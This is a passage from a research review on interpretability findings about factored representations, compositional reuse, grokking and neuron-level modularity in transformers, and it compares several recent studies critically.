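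Models with 480 dimensions also ended up close to the factored prediction, even though they had ample room for the full joint code, and so did models trained on longer sequences. This suggests that lack of room alone doesn't explain the result for the 120-dimensional stream, which is too small to hold the joint code.

To test whether each process has its own subspace, which low dimensionality alone does not show, Shai and colleagues varied the symbols of each process in turn while keeping the other four fixed, and recorded which directions in the residual stream changed. The dimensions of the five resulting subspaces added up to 14, and together the subspaces spanned 12, so they were nearly, but not exactly, perpendicular. Before training, they had overlapped heavily.

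The separation began before the first layer. The residual stream's starting vectors, one for each token, varied in about 12 main directions. Describing a token's five symbols takes 12 directions, two for each process with three symbols and three for each process with four. The model learned which tokens had symbols in common using only the statistics of the sequences.

### Why the networks factored

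In a second experiment, the processes formed a chain in which the symbols from one process changed how the next ones behaved. The token still revealed all five symbols, so a model could use it to update its estimate for each process separately. A factored code therefore lost no information, and the network again settled at 10 dimensions.

In a third experiment, a factored code did lose information. Shai and colleagues replaced between 0.1% and 50% of the tokens with random ones, so the five symbols in a token were either all informative or all uninformative. Because the model can't distinguish the two cases, its estimates for the five processes become correlated, and only a joint code can record those correlations.

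At every noise level, the networks' representations first shrank to about ten dimensions, within hundreds of training steps. With up to 5% noise, they ended up almost the same as without noise. With 10% or more, the networks slowly added dimensions and recovered accuracy they had lost by using the factored code. Even at the highest noise level, the final representation resembled a factored code more than a joint one.

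Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have a built-in bias toward factored representations. The results fit the finding that networks learn simple structure before complex structure, but the networks at least partly replaced the simpler representation when a more complex one gave noticeably better predictions.

The perpendicular directions emerged here without weight decay, an explicit penalty on large weights. In the earlier example of a state with room for two numbers, such a penalty favoured these directions. The way a transformer produces its output may be one cause, though the experiments did not test this. The transformer calculates a score for each token as a weighted sum over the residual stream, and the scores determine the logarithms of the probabilities. When the processes are independent, a token's probability is the product of five symbol probabilities, so its logarithm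 is a sum of five terms, one for each process. A factored code can supply these terms separately for the output step to add, which may be part of why the network factors.

Factored codes do not seem to require attention. Shai and colleagues also trained recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and carry a single state forward. These also tended towards factored codes, though less strongly. One with a 64-dimensional state used about 16 dimensions.

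The main limitation of these data for porby's argument is that later losses add no pressure to represent anything beyond what next-token prediction requires. The state of each process corresponds exactly to the probabilities of its next symbol, so predicting the next token well already requires the whole predictive vector. On the Othello board, by contrast, some squares matter only for later moves. Training a myopic model on these data would create the same pressure to represent all five processes, but nobody has done this.

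The experiments also don't show whether the networks reuse computation. In the main experiment, the three processes with three symbols followed identical rules. The network could have used one mechanism to track all three or learned a separate copy of it for each. Shai and colleagues measured where the information was but did not examine which heads and neurons put it there. Ablating one head at a time and checking whether predictions for all three processes got worse would help settle this.

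They also suggest that large language models face far stronger pressure to factor, because a joint code for everything in the world would never fit into a residual stream. That is plausible, but the models in their experiments had at most four layers.

### Facts that the upper layers cannot use

Factored storage is of limited use unless the network can apply what it stores wherever it is needed. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue et al., 2024) tests this by having a model combine facts without writing down any intermediate steps. For example, from "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", the model should be able to complete "Barack's wife was born in".

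The experiment trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 facts, 20 about each of 2,000 invented entities. Training also included many two-step combinations of facts, but these drew on only 95% of the facts. The model saw the other 5% only as single facts. One test used new combinations of facts from the 95%, and a harder one used combinations of facts from the 5%.

After about 14,000 training steps, the model answered more than 99% of the training examples correctly but reached at most 9.2% on the easier test. With about 50 times as much training, it became almost perfect on that test. Researchers call such late generalisation grokking. Accuracy on the harder test stayed at zero, even after two million steps, and larger models and datasets made no difference.

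To find out why, Wang and colleagues replaced individual internal states with states from other inputs and measured how often the answer changed. They also applied the model's output step to intermediate layers to see which token each state was closest to. In the trained model, the lower layers look up Barack's wife, so "Michelle" is available halfway up the network, at the position of "wife". The upper layers then look up Michelle's year of birth at the next position.

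On the harder test, the lower layers still retrieved the right person, but the second lookup failed. The upper layers can only look up facts stored in those same layers, and training does not push them to store a fact that never appears as the second step of a combination. Michelle's year of birth was stored only in layers that had already run by the time of the second lookup.

This happens because a transformer shares its weights across positions but not across layers. For example, a lookup in layer 2 cannot use a result that first appears in layer 5, so the network has to learn a second copy of the lookup after layer 5.

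A second task supports this explanation. Wang and colleagues trained the same kind of model to compare two entities, such as deciding which of two people is older. Neither lookup depends on the result of the other, so the model did both in its lower layers, at two different positions, using one stored set of facts. This time it also succeeded on facts that had never appeared in a comparison. Both tasks require two facts and a rule for combining them, but composition requires using the same stored facts at different depths, and a transformer by design reuses its weights across positions but not across layers.

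Training did favour compact solutions in the composition task. Wang and colleagues attribute the grokking to the relative efficiency of the competing circuits. In one setting, training contained 7.2 two-step combinations for every fact that could appear in them, or about 274,000. Memorising these along with the single facts means storing about 314,000 items, whereas a circuit with two lookups needs at most two copies of each fact, or 80,000 items. The model switched to this circuit sooner when weight decay was stronger. A single shared copy would need only 40,000 items, but the model could not reach that solution however strongly training favoured simplicity, because its layers have no way to share a copy.

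The first half of the circuit is also a breadcrumb. At the position of "wife", the text so far is the same whether the answer or another step comes next. The single facts train the model to predict "Michelle" at this point, and it can then use the result in two-step combinations. So the model could learn to find the intermediate person without the loss on the later token.

### Getting round the limit on depth

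If a network runs the same layers several times, facts stored in those layers are available at every pass. Wang and colleagues found that a variant of this design improved performance on the harder composition test, which supports their diagnosis.

More recent work suggests a weaker link between grokking and shared circuits. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) studied two-step reasoning in transformers that share weights between layers. On combinations of familiar facts, the models followed the same reasoning path before and after grokking, and grokking fitted memorised facts into a structure that already existed. The paper also found that grokking and acquiring a general circuit can each occur without the other. Researchers therefore have to examine the circuit to show that a model has learned a shared one, because late success on new combinations is not enough evidence.

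A model with ordinary layers can also get around the limit by writing down the intermediate result. Once "Michelle" is in the text, the model processes it from the first layer at a new position, so the lower layers can look up her year of birth. The model thus reuses its layers across positions rather than across depth. *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?* (2025) cites an analysis by Johnston and Belrose, which found that two-step reasoning in a single pass often forces a model to "learn each fact twice", and that writing out the steps avoids this.

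*Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (2023) shows that a transformer with a single layer can learn to compose functions. The model was trained on 50 random chains of five functions, with every intermediate result written out. At each step, it attended to the token that named the current function and the token that held the latest result. Transformers could also apply chains they had not been trained on, as long as the functions came in the usual order.

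LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, failed in the same setting. The best of them were almost perfect on the chains from training, but none got more than 28.8% right on new ones. Recurrent networks also use the same weights at every position, so sharing weights across positions is not enough for this kind of reuse. Transformers may have done better because they can fetch exactly the two tokens that matter, although the comparison doesn't isolate that ability.

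### Attention as a way to combine operations

Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Attention as a Hypernetwork*, offer a more specific account of how attention could support new combinations. A hypernetwork is a network that produces the weights of another network. They show that a layer with several attention heads can be written in this form. Its output at one position is

Σₖ (Σₕ aₕₖ OₕVₕ) xₖ

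Here xₖ is the layer's input at position k, aₕₖ is the weight that head h gives to that position, and Vₕ and Oₕ are the matrices that the head uses to read its input and write its result. The expression in brackets is a single matrix that combines the matrices of all the heads. The heads' weights for position k act as a short code that selects the operation. If one head copies the grammatical number of a noun and another copies the language, a code of (0.8, 0) copies only the number and (0.8, 0.8) copies both.

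This is an algebraic identity, so it also applies to untrained transformers. Schug and colleagues argue that it encourages reuse because every pair of positions uses the same set of matrices. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained models show such reuse.

Schug and colleagues' main test is a symbolic version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which people infer the rules behind a grid of figures and fill in the last one. Each figure consists of four numbers, and each number follows one of eight rules, such as addition or a constant step. The order of the numbers also changes between columns, so the model has to work out which numbers belong together. They kept a quarter of the rule combinations out of training. With enough data and large enough models, transformers solved about 80% of problems with those combinations. An answer counted only if all four numbers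 were right, so 80% corresponds to about 95% accuracy on each number if errors are independent.

The codes in the final layer clustered by rule. A simple classifier trained to recognise the rule from the code also worked on the new combinations, and in one model the codes for addition and subtraction were similar. This suggests that the model uses the same operation for a rule in every combination. The evidence is correlational, since nobody copied a code from one problem into another to test whether the model would then apply that code's rule.

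Models with only one head did noticeably worse on new combinations. This fits the theory, because a single head can't mix several matrices. But a single head also can't attend to different positions for different purposes, which may be the real reason these models did worse. Schug and colleagues therefore modified attention so that the code configures a small non-linear network instead of a single matrix. This improved performance on new combinations, especially in small models and with little data, but only when combined with a change in how the model scales its attention weights.

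A second task shows a limit to this kind of reuse. The models had to infer logical functions from examples, each of which combined terms such as "x₁ and not x₂". They could handle new combinations of terms they had seen in training. None could handle combinations of terms it had never seen, even though these combinations used the same "and", "or" and "not". The models had learned to reuse whole terms, but had not broken them down into smaller parts, which would have been more widely useful.

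### Coverage and scale

The strongest evidence on what training data must contain comes from networks that are not language models. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) trained plain feedforward networks on tasks that each combined a few modules from a fixed set. Each module was a matrix of weights, and each task was a small network whose weights were a sum of the chosen matrices. The trained network received an input and a task description, and had to produce the small network's output.

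Training on more tasks and using larger networks each improved performance on combinations left out of training. If networks reused computation mainly because they lacked room to memorise, larger networks should reuse less. The benefit of size and the finding that 480-dimensional transformers still factored both count against the idea that reuse depends on limited capacity.

Redhardt and colleagues also prove that the number of neurons a general solution needs grows only linearly with the number of modules. Going from 16 modules to 32 makes a list of all three-module combinations about nine times as long (from 560 to 4,960), while the general solution at most roughly doubles in size. The proof shows that such a solution exists, but whether gradient descent will find it is still an open question.

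Adding data helped only if every module appeared in the training tasks and the modules were connected through the combinations they appeared in. If modules 1 to 8 only ever appear with one another, and so do modules 9 to 16, the data fit several different rules for combining the two groups and do not determine which is right. Having a few very common modules did no harm, but having a few rare ones did, because a network can easily memorise a handful of cases instead of learning the module behind them. Here a bias against rarely useful machinery leads to a special-purpose solution for rare cases, which is the reverse of what porby's argument might suggest.

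When the networks generalised, a linear probe could decode from their hidden layers which modules a task used. This held even when the task description was just a set of examples, from which no linear probe could decode the modules directly. Some other networks received an explicit list of the modules but still failed on new combinations, and their deeper layers had lost the list. Giving a network separated information therefore doesn't ensure that it will process the information part by part.

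*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found that accuracy fell by 27–95% on combinations of visual concepts that were missing from training, and that adding more images of familiar combinations did not solve the problem. Generalisation improved when the training set covered more values of each concept, even at the same total size. According to the paper, wider coverage of combinations forces a model to represent each concept as a separate component that it adds to the others. On this account, the pressure to factor comes from the data. The neural race reduction points the same way, since shared pathways dominated reliably only once training covered enough of the routes.

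*COGITAO* (2025), a set of visual puzzles built from simple transformations, tested the claim about model size directly. Increasing two transformer designs from one million to 25 million parameters did not noticeably improve their performance on new combinations, even though one design was looped, meaning it applies the same layers repeatedly. But every model trained on the same 100,000 examples, and Redhardt and colleagues found that size helps when there is enough data. The two results are compatible if a larger network needs broad coverage before it can benefit from its size.

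The amount of coverage needed depends on the architecture. Redhardt and colleagues report that transformers need fewer training tasks than plain feedforward networks. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, once the comparison model had learned the rule from other facts, it needed only to see a new fact on its own, while the composition model needed to see each fact as the second step of some combination. Common facts probably appear as a second step many times in a large collection of text. Many rare facts may never appear that way, and an ordinary transformer would have nothing in its upper layers to reuse for them.

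## Are different abilities carried by different neurons?

Researchers who look for separation in a model trained on ordinary text have to choose the abilities themselves. They identify the set of neurons that matter most for each ability, measure how much these sets overlap, and ablate one set at a time. The results depend heavily on which abilities they compare and how they rank the neurons.

### Specialised groups in T5

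In an early study, *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested two models, T5 and Switch Transformer, on 576 narrow abilities, which they call sub-functions. Of these, 529 involved telling apart two senses of a word, 39 involved recognising true statements of fact, and eight were classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. For each sub-function, they ranked the neurons by how well each neuron's activation alone predicted the right answer.

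Switch Transformer is a mixture of experts. In this design, some feedforward layers consist of several smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only one or a few of them. This lets the model have many more weights without doing more computation per token. T5 has no experts, so Zhang and colleagues grouped the neurons in each of its layers by related activity, without changing what the model computes.

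Neurons for the same kind of sub-function tended to fall into the same groups. In T5, 34% of the groups contained more of the best neurons for word senses than chance would explain, compared with 25% of randomly formed groups. The figures were 21% and 6% for facts, and 12% and under 1% for classification.

Zhang and colleagues then added noise to the groups in T5's last four layers that best predicted the answers to four classification tasks. Disturbing about 3% of all the groups in the model reduced accuracy to roughly the level of guessing. This is good evidence that the groups matter, but weak evidence that different abilities depend on different groups. The noise also reduced performance on five other classification datasets that were not used to choose the groups. The experiment did not test whether the model could still distinguish word senses or recognise facts, so disturbing groups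 that every ability uses could have had the same effect.

They also followed both models through training. The ranking of groups by usefulness became stable after about 15% of training, while the ranking of single neurons took about 75%. Averaging over many neurons makes any ranking steadier, but it doesn't explain the whole difference, because the ranking of randomly formed groups took longer to stabilize than the ranking of the real ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training sets up a coarse modular structure first and settles the functions of individual neurons later.

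All these measurements come from the models' encoders, where attention runs in both directions, and T5 learned by filling in missing stretches of text. So porby's explanation does not apply here, and specialised groups of neurons can evidently form without next-token prediction.

### Four kinds of reasoning in large language models

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) examines whether next-token predictors separate abilities that rely on different networks in the human brain. Its 46 tasks cover language (8 tasks), formal reasoning such as arithmetic, logic and code (20), physical reasoning (9) and social reasoning (9). It tests six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, all further trained to follow instructions.

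Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ slightly but require different answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". A researcher could find the neurons behind this choice by copying one neuron's activation at a time from the first prompt into the second and measuring how the output changes. But each feedforward neuron would need its own run, and these models have one to three million of them.

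Attribution patching estimates the effects of all the neurons at once:

1. Run the model on both prompts and record each neuron's activation at the last token before the answer.
2. Subtract one activation from the other.
3. Calculate how much a small change in the neuron's activation would change the model's preference for one answer over the other. This is a gradient, and one backward pass gives it for every neuron.
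4. Multiply the difference by the gradient, and add up the results over all pairs in the task.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3.0 on the plural prompt and 1.0 on the singular one, and its gradient is 0.2. Its score is (3.0 − 1.0) × 0.2 = 0.4. A neuron whose activation differs by 5.0 but whose gradient is only 0.01 scores 0.05, because it responds to the change but hardly affects the verb. The scores are approximate, since they assume the output changes in proportion to the activation.

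For each task, Han and colleagues kept the 0.1% of neurons with the highest scores. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains.

Because the sets are equally large, an overlap of 12.9% means that two tasks in the same domain share about 23% of their top neurons. Tasks in different domains share about 6%, which is still roughly 60 times what two random sets of this size would share. The models therefore have some neurons specific to one task, some shared within a domain, and a smaller number that matter in several domains.

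Han and colleagues tested what the neurons do by changing the activations of one task's top neurons while the model performed another task. They replaced each activation with its value on the other prompt in the pair, which has a different correct answer. The table shows the average drop in accuracy in percentage points.

| Neurons taken from | Loss on other tasks in the same domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
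|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| All domains | 25.9 | 2.5 |

The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant, but the other three differences were. In a demonstration on a single question, the model without its language neurons still correctly explained how heat affects a rubber band, but it made grammatical mistakes. Without its physical-reasoning neurons, it gave a fluent but incorrect explanation.

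However, the intervention in the table inserts a signal that favours the wrong answer, as well as removing a neuron's contribution. In one of the models, Qwen2.5-32B, Han and colleagues also set the activations to zero or to their average. The loss within formal reasoning fell from 32.9 points to 6.2 with zeros and 8.0 with averages, and the loss within social reasoning fell from 5.6 to 1.5 and 1.9. The damage outside each domain stayed below one point, so the neurons were still selective, but the model kept most of its performance without them.

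A developer who wants to delete an ability would not solve this problem by removing more neurons. When Han and colleagues used the original method to interfere with the top 5% of neurons in the same model, accuracy fell by 43.0 points within the domain but also by 16.6 points outside it.

Tasks in the same domain also have similar wording, which could produce neuron overlap without any common reasoning. Han and colleagues therefore grouped the tasks by neuron overlap and, separately, by several measures of prompt similarity. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement with the four domains, neuron overlap scored 0.78 and the best measure of prompt similarity scored 0.39. Being in the same domain still predicted greater overlap after they controlled for prompt similarity, although the effect was smallest with the most informative measure of meaning.

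The smallest GPT-2 model, which solved most of the language tasks but almost none of the others, served as a further check. Its neurons separated language from the other tasks but did not clearly separate the three kinds of reasoning. This makes it less likely that the prompts alone produced the pattern in the larger models. But GPT-2 usually ranked the same answer higher for both prompts in a reasoning pair, so there was little successful reasoning for the method to trace. Following one large model through training would be a better test, because it could show whether separation appears as the model acquires each ability.

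### Languages separate, but academic subjects do not

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, reached a more negative conclusion about academic subjects. They examined three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and 939,008 feedforward neurons between them. Instead of pairs of prompts, they used a neuron's average activation, ignoring its sign, over text from each of four domains. The neuron's share for a domain is

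share = average activation in that domain ÷ sum of the averages in all four domains

A neuron with no preference has a 25% share in each of the four domains. A neuron with averages of 6, 2, 1 and 1 has a 60% share in the first domain. Armstrong and colleagues call a neuron selective if its share in any domain exceeds 60%.

They made this comparison for two sets of domains. The first was academic subjects (quantitative reasoning, biomedicine, the humanities and social sciences, and elementary science), and the second was English, Spanish, Chinese and program code. For each domain, they then switched off the 2% of neurons that most favoured it and subtracted the effect of switching off the same number of random neurons.

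| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons selective for a subject | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neurons selective for a language or code | 1.14% | 0.65% | 0.84% |
| Average increase in loss on the neurons' own language or code | 1.82 | 2.19 | 3.37 |
| Average increase in loss on the other three | −0.01 | −0.06 | 0.01 |
| Change in maths accuracy without the code neurons, in points | −17.3 | −24.0 | −16.0 |

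Switching off the Chinese neurons in Mistral-7B raised the loss on Chinese by 8.58 but the loss on English by only 0.013. An increase of 8.58 means the correct token received about 5,000 times less probability.

Removing the neurons for an academic subject lowered accuracy by 12 to 18 points on that subject and by 3 to 8 points on the others. Armstrong and colleagues describe this pattern as flat, although it leans slightly towards the neurons' own subject. Much of the damage to other subjects came from removing the elementary science neurons, which affected every subject.

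A linear probe could still identify the subject from the models' activations more than 85% of the time. Similarly, the state in an earlier example that stored A + B and A − B contained both A and B without storing them separately.

The sets of neurons for different subjects hardly overlapped, even though switching them off did not have selective effects. The low overlap is largely a consequence of the ranking, since a neuron with a high share for one subject has less left for the others. Without an ablation, it is therefore poor evidence that different subjects rely on different neurons.

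A search for modules in Qwen2.5 has a similar problem. *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an algorithm that sorts neurons and texts into modules together, without predefined domains. The algorithm moves each neuron or text to the module where it most improves a score, which is higher when activation within modules is strong and the modules are similar in size. Recognisable functions such as programming and writing emerged with ten modules, and writing divided into creative, formal and professional writing when the number was raised to twenty.

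But the algorithm assigns every neuron to exactly one module, so it can't identify neurons that belong to several. Yu and colleagues also showed that a simple classifier can predict a new text's category from the modules' average activations. With 15 modules, it was right 82% of the time in the 7-billion-parameter model. Like the results from the probes for academic subjects, this is evidence that the information is present, but it doesn't show what removing a module would do.

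### Why the two August results seem to disagree

The paper on kinds of reasoning and the one on academic subjects, both from August 2026, conflict less than they appear to, partly because a single subject can require several abilities. One biomedical question might require recalling the name of a nerve, another calculating a dose, and a third working out the effect of a blocked artery. A model could use separate neurons for recall, arithmetic and physical reasoning and still have none that serve only biomedicine.

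The methods also detect different neurons. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2.0 on 2% of biomedical tokens, where it helps choose the right answer, and 0.1 on all other tokens. Its average activation is 0.138 in biomedicine and 0.1 in the other three subjects, so its biomedical share is only 32%. Armstrong and colleagues would not count it as selective. Attribution patching could give it a high score, because its activation changes by 1.9 on the tokens where the answer depends on it.

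Attribution patching has the opposite weakness. It gives a neuron a score of zero if the neuron responds equally to both prompts in a pair, even if the model's output depends heavily on that neuron. It would therefore miss a neuron that represents "this text is about medicine" if both prompts were about medicine.

The cut-offs also make the contrast look sharper. Selecting the top 0.1% of neurons always yields some, while a fixed threshold of 60% may yield none. When Han and colleagues selected the top 0.05%, the overlap within domains was 5.4 times the overlap across domains, but at the top 5% it was only 1.4 times. Their interventions on Qwen2.5-32B caused 4.7 times as much damage within domains as across them at the top 1%, and 2.6 times as much at the top 5%. For academic subjects, Armstrong and colleagues removed 2% of the neurons and found ratios of up to 2.4. The two interventions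 differ, so these ratios are not strictly comparable, but they are much closer than you would expect from the labels "modular" and "flat".

Model size may also matter, since the largest model in one study has 7 billion parameters and the smallest in the other has 24 billion. But among the larger models, separation did not increase steadily with size. The overlap ratio was 3.5 for the model with 24 billion parameters, 4.8 and 5.9 for the two with 32 billion, and 4.3 for the one with 123 billion. Running both methods on the same model, with both sets of domains, would show how much each difference contributes to the disagreement.

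### Neurons that many abilities need

Both studies also set aside neurons that are strongly active all the time. Armstrong and colleagues excluded the 0.1% of neurons with the highest average activation, because removing them damages performance in every domain. Attribution patching gives a low score to any neuron whose activation barely changes between the two prompts.

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, looked for these neurons deliberately. They gave each model four prompts, covering general knowledge, maths, code and multilingual ability, and selected neurons that were among the most active on all four. They use "neuron" broadly, to include individual channels in the attention heads' weight matrices. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, switching off 90 of these "keystone neurons", or 0.007% of the total, reduced the scores on all four benchmarks to zero, while switching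 off 90 random ones hardly affected them. Rewording the prompts produced nearly the same set of keystone neurons.

A model that scores zero may still have some of its abilities. Qwen3-8B's scores also fell to zero, but it still predicted ordinary text almost as well as before, with its average loss rising by about 0.2 on one collection of web text. Its answers may have broken down for a reason unrelated to what it knows. In the Llama model, prediction of ordinary text collapsed as well.

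Large models therefore seem to combine a small core of keystone neurons, which almost everything depends on, with more specialised neurons. The fact that many tasks depend on the core doesn't show that they reuse the same operation. Researchers would have to find out what the keystone neurons compute to know whether they do.

### Does separation follow the training data?

Armstrong and colleagues argue that different abilities develop separate neurons if and only if their training data uses mostly different tokens. Chinese text and Python code have few tokens in common, so they mostly train different neurons. Questions about biology and physics use much the same English, so they train overlapping neurons.

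This fits the neural race, in which each input domain had its own input weights but all domains shared a hidden layer. If languages differ mainly in their words, their separate neurons should be near the network's input and output. The Spanish and Chinese neurons were concentrated in the final layers. Removing the Chinese neurons may therefore impair a model's ability to produce Chinese words more than its ability to understand Chinese, which would be compatible with shared multilingual features in the middle layers.

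The physical and social tasks in Han and colleagues' study, and most of the language tasks, use ordinary English, yet these three domains depend on partly different neurons. Language showed the most selective damage of the four domains studied. These results make it harder to defend the claim that separation forms only where tokens differ. The division between these three domains more likely reflects the computations that the tasks require than the tokens they contain.

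Armstrong and colleagues also found that switching off the Chinese neurons reduced accuracy on maths problems by 10.0 points in Llama-3.2-3B, by 1.3 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and hardly at all in Mistral-7B. They attribute these differences to how much Chinese mathematics each model was probably trained on, but they did not measure it. Qwen, a Chinese model family, was probably trained on more of it than Llama, so their explanation would predict a larger drop in Qwen. The test also used only 150 problems, so even the 10-point drop is only about twice its standard error.

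Han and colleagues suggest that models separate abilities to prevent interference. Predicting the end of a detective novel may require logic, knowledge of people's motives and an understanding of how bullets travel, all at once. If the same neurons handled all three, the signals for each could interfere with one another, and learning about one could damage what the model had learned about another. This damage would resemble the way conflicting gradients slow learning in shared parts.

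If the separation between abilities follows divisions in the data, abilities that rarely occur in the same text should separate most. But if it prevents interference between simultaneous computations, abilities that often occur together should separate most.

Neither group changed the training data, so both explanations are conjectures. An experimenter could test them by training several small models on equal amounts of material for two abilities and varying how often the same passage requires both. To isolate the effect of tokens, they could also replace each word in the biology texts with its own artificial substitute and keep the sentence structure. If a model trained on the altered texts developed separate biology neurons and one trained on the originals did not, that would be strong evidence for the data-based explanation.

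### What measurements of single neurons can miss

Superposition makes the failure to find neurons for academic subjects hard to interpret. Suppose a model represents biology by raising two neurons together, and law by raising the first and lowering the second. Each neuron responds equally strongly to both subjects, so removing either neuron would damage the representations of both subjects. But the two features lie in perpendicular directions, so a researcher could remove the biology direction and leave law intact. The negative result therefore rules out neurons that strongly prefer one subject, but not separate features for each subject.

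Superposition is much less of a problem for the positive result on languages. If switching off a set of neurons destroys a model's Chinese but leaves its English intact, its English can't depend heavily on those neurons, even if they also help store other features.

One alternative to studying neurons is to study the features found by sparse autoencoders, which Rofin and colleagues used on Gemma 2. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that in feedforward layers, many of these features were easier to interpret than neurons, but many others never became active. Switching to features doesn't necessarily give a short list of parts either. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), attribution gave a non-zero score to about 10,700 to 31,100 such features in Gemma 2 2B on each example, although many of these scores may be tiny.

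Neurons may also be better units of analysis than researchers feared. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that feedforward neurons describe a model's behaviour as sparsely as autoencoder features do. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model chose a singular or plural verb. When the task was to name the capital of the state containing a given city, small groups of neurons represented individual steps, such as getting from the city to the state. This supports using attribution to find neurons for a particular operation, but it doesn't justify a measure that averages activations over whole texts.

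The ranking can also miss functions that are spread across many neurons. If 50,000 neurons each contribute a little to a general operation, few of them may reach the top 0.1% for any task. A few hundred neurons that contribute a lot to a specialised operation will fill the list instead. The top of the ranking would then look more modular than the whole model, which may be one reason the ratio of overlaps falls as the cut-off becomes less strict.

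### Separate neurons and reused operations

The code neurons show that part of a model can be separate by one standard and reused by another. Removing them had little effect on ordinary English, but it reduced accuracy on maths problems written in English more than removing the English neurons did. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, removing random neurons happened to improve the score, so the loss measured against the intact model was 12 points, less than the figure in the table. In the other two models, the loss against the intact model was larger than the table's figure.

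Armstrong and colleagues conclude that these neurons carry mathematical reasoning. The neurons might instead handle digits, symbols or the step-by-step updating of quantities, all of which are more common in code than in encyclopaedia articles and useful for solving maths problems. Either way, maths and code rely on some of the same neurons, which agrees with Han and colleagues' finding that tasks involving the two have many top neurons in common.

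Low overlap between two sets of neurons, by contrast, is weak evidence about reuse. Both August studies examined only feedforward neurons, so an attention head that copies information for all 46 tasks would not appear in either. The two sets might contain separate copies of the same operation, just as transformers had to store facts twice to answer two-step questions, or they might perform different operations that could not be shared.

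Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, found circuits for ten tasks in five models. Half of the tasks tested the form of language, such as grammar, and half tested its use, such as reasoning and recalling facts. Circuits for the form tasks overlapped little with those for the use tasks, but they also overlapped little with each other, so the low overlap between the two groups doesn't show that the form tasks share a mechanism of their own.

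Hanna and colleagues then ran the model on one task using only the circuit they had found for another. Circuits for tasks about form did better on other form tasks than on reasoning and recall tasks, while circuits for reasoning and recall did better on other tasks of that kind than on form tasks. Related tasks may therefore rely on interchangeable or partly shared mechanisms even when their circuits have few parts in common.

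Different abilities using different neurons would count against porby's claim only if those neurons duplicated the same calculation, for example, if one group compared prices and another compared temperatures. A neuron that helps to choose Chinese characters has no use in English, so a model with separate Chinese neurons may still be reusing every part as widely as that part's function allows.

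## Are the same circuits reused across tasks?

If next-token training pushes transformers toward reusable parts, two tasks that depend on different neurons should still often share attention heads. Researchers test this by finding the heads and neurons that carry out each task and comparing the two circuits.

### Induction heads

The induction head, which completed the name in the Dr Okafor example, is the simplest part that transformers are known to reuse. It can continue any repeated sequence, including ones that never occurred in training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argues that these heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, meaning a model's ability to pick up a pattern or task from its prompt without any change to its weights.

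In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters learned from the prompt to predict artificial token sequences. Ablating all induction heads reduced the two smaller models to chance. The largest model did much worse but still beat chance. Ablating the same number of other heads had little effect. The experiment confirms that induction heads matter for completing patterns, but not that every kind of in-context learning depends on them.

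### Names and colours in GPT-2 Medium

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) ran an early test of whether larger circuits are reused, in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. They studied two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, which has about 350 million parameters and is small by current standards. In the first task, the prompt says that Matthew and Robert are at school and that Robert gives a ring to someone, and the model has to name Matthew. In the second, the prompt describes a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of the pencil.

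Merullo and colleagues found both circuits by path patching, which runs the model on two prompts with different answers, such as one in which Robert gives the ring and one in which Matthew does. The experimenter copies one head's output from the first run into the second, but lets the change reach only a chosen destination, such as the final output or another head. If the model's preference between the two names shifts, that connection affects the answer. The researchers started with the heads that affect the output directly, then worked backwards to the heads that influence those.

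| Step | Names | Colours |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a repetition | "Robert" has appeared before | "pencil" has appeared before |
| Pass the result on | Inhibition heads turn attention away from "Robert" | Content-gatherer heads direct attention to the pencil's colour |
| Copy the answer | Mover heads copy "Matthew" | Mover heads copy "blue" |

The two circuits shared 25 of their 32 distinct heads (78%), counting the top 2% of heads at each stage. The naming circuit also had three inhibition heads and a "negative mover" head, which lowers the probability of the token it attends to. The colour circuit had three content-gatherer heads instead.

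The model named the right colour only 49.6% of the time, although it always chose one of the three colours offered. The inhibition heads were active in this task too, but they spread their signal over all the colours. When Merullo and colleagues forced these heads and the negative mover to attend only to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes.

The intervention gave the heads information about which colours were wrong, so a large improvement is less surprising than it looks. Intervening on the negative mover head alone raised accuracy to 78.1%, as one might expect, since that head suppresses whatever it attends to. Intervening on the inhibition heads alone raised it to 81.5%, which is more informative. After the intervention, the mover heads paid less attention to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer, as expected from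 their role in the naming circuit. The connection between inhibition heads and mover heads therefore works in a task where the model doesn't normally make good use of it.

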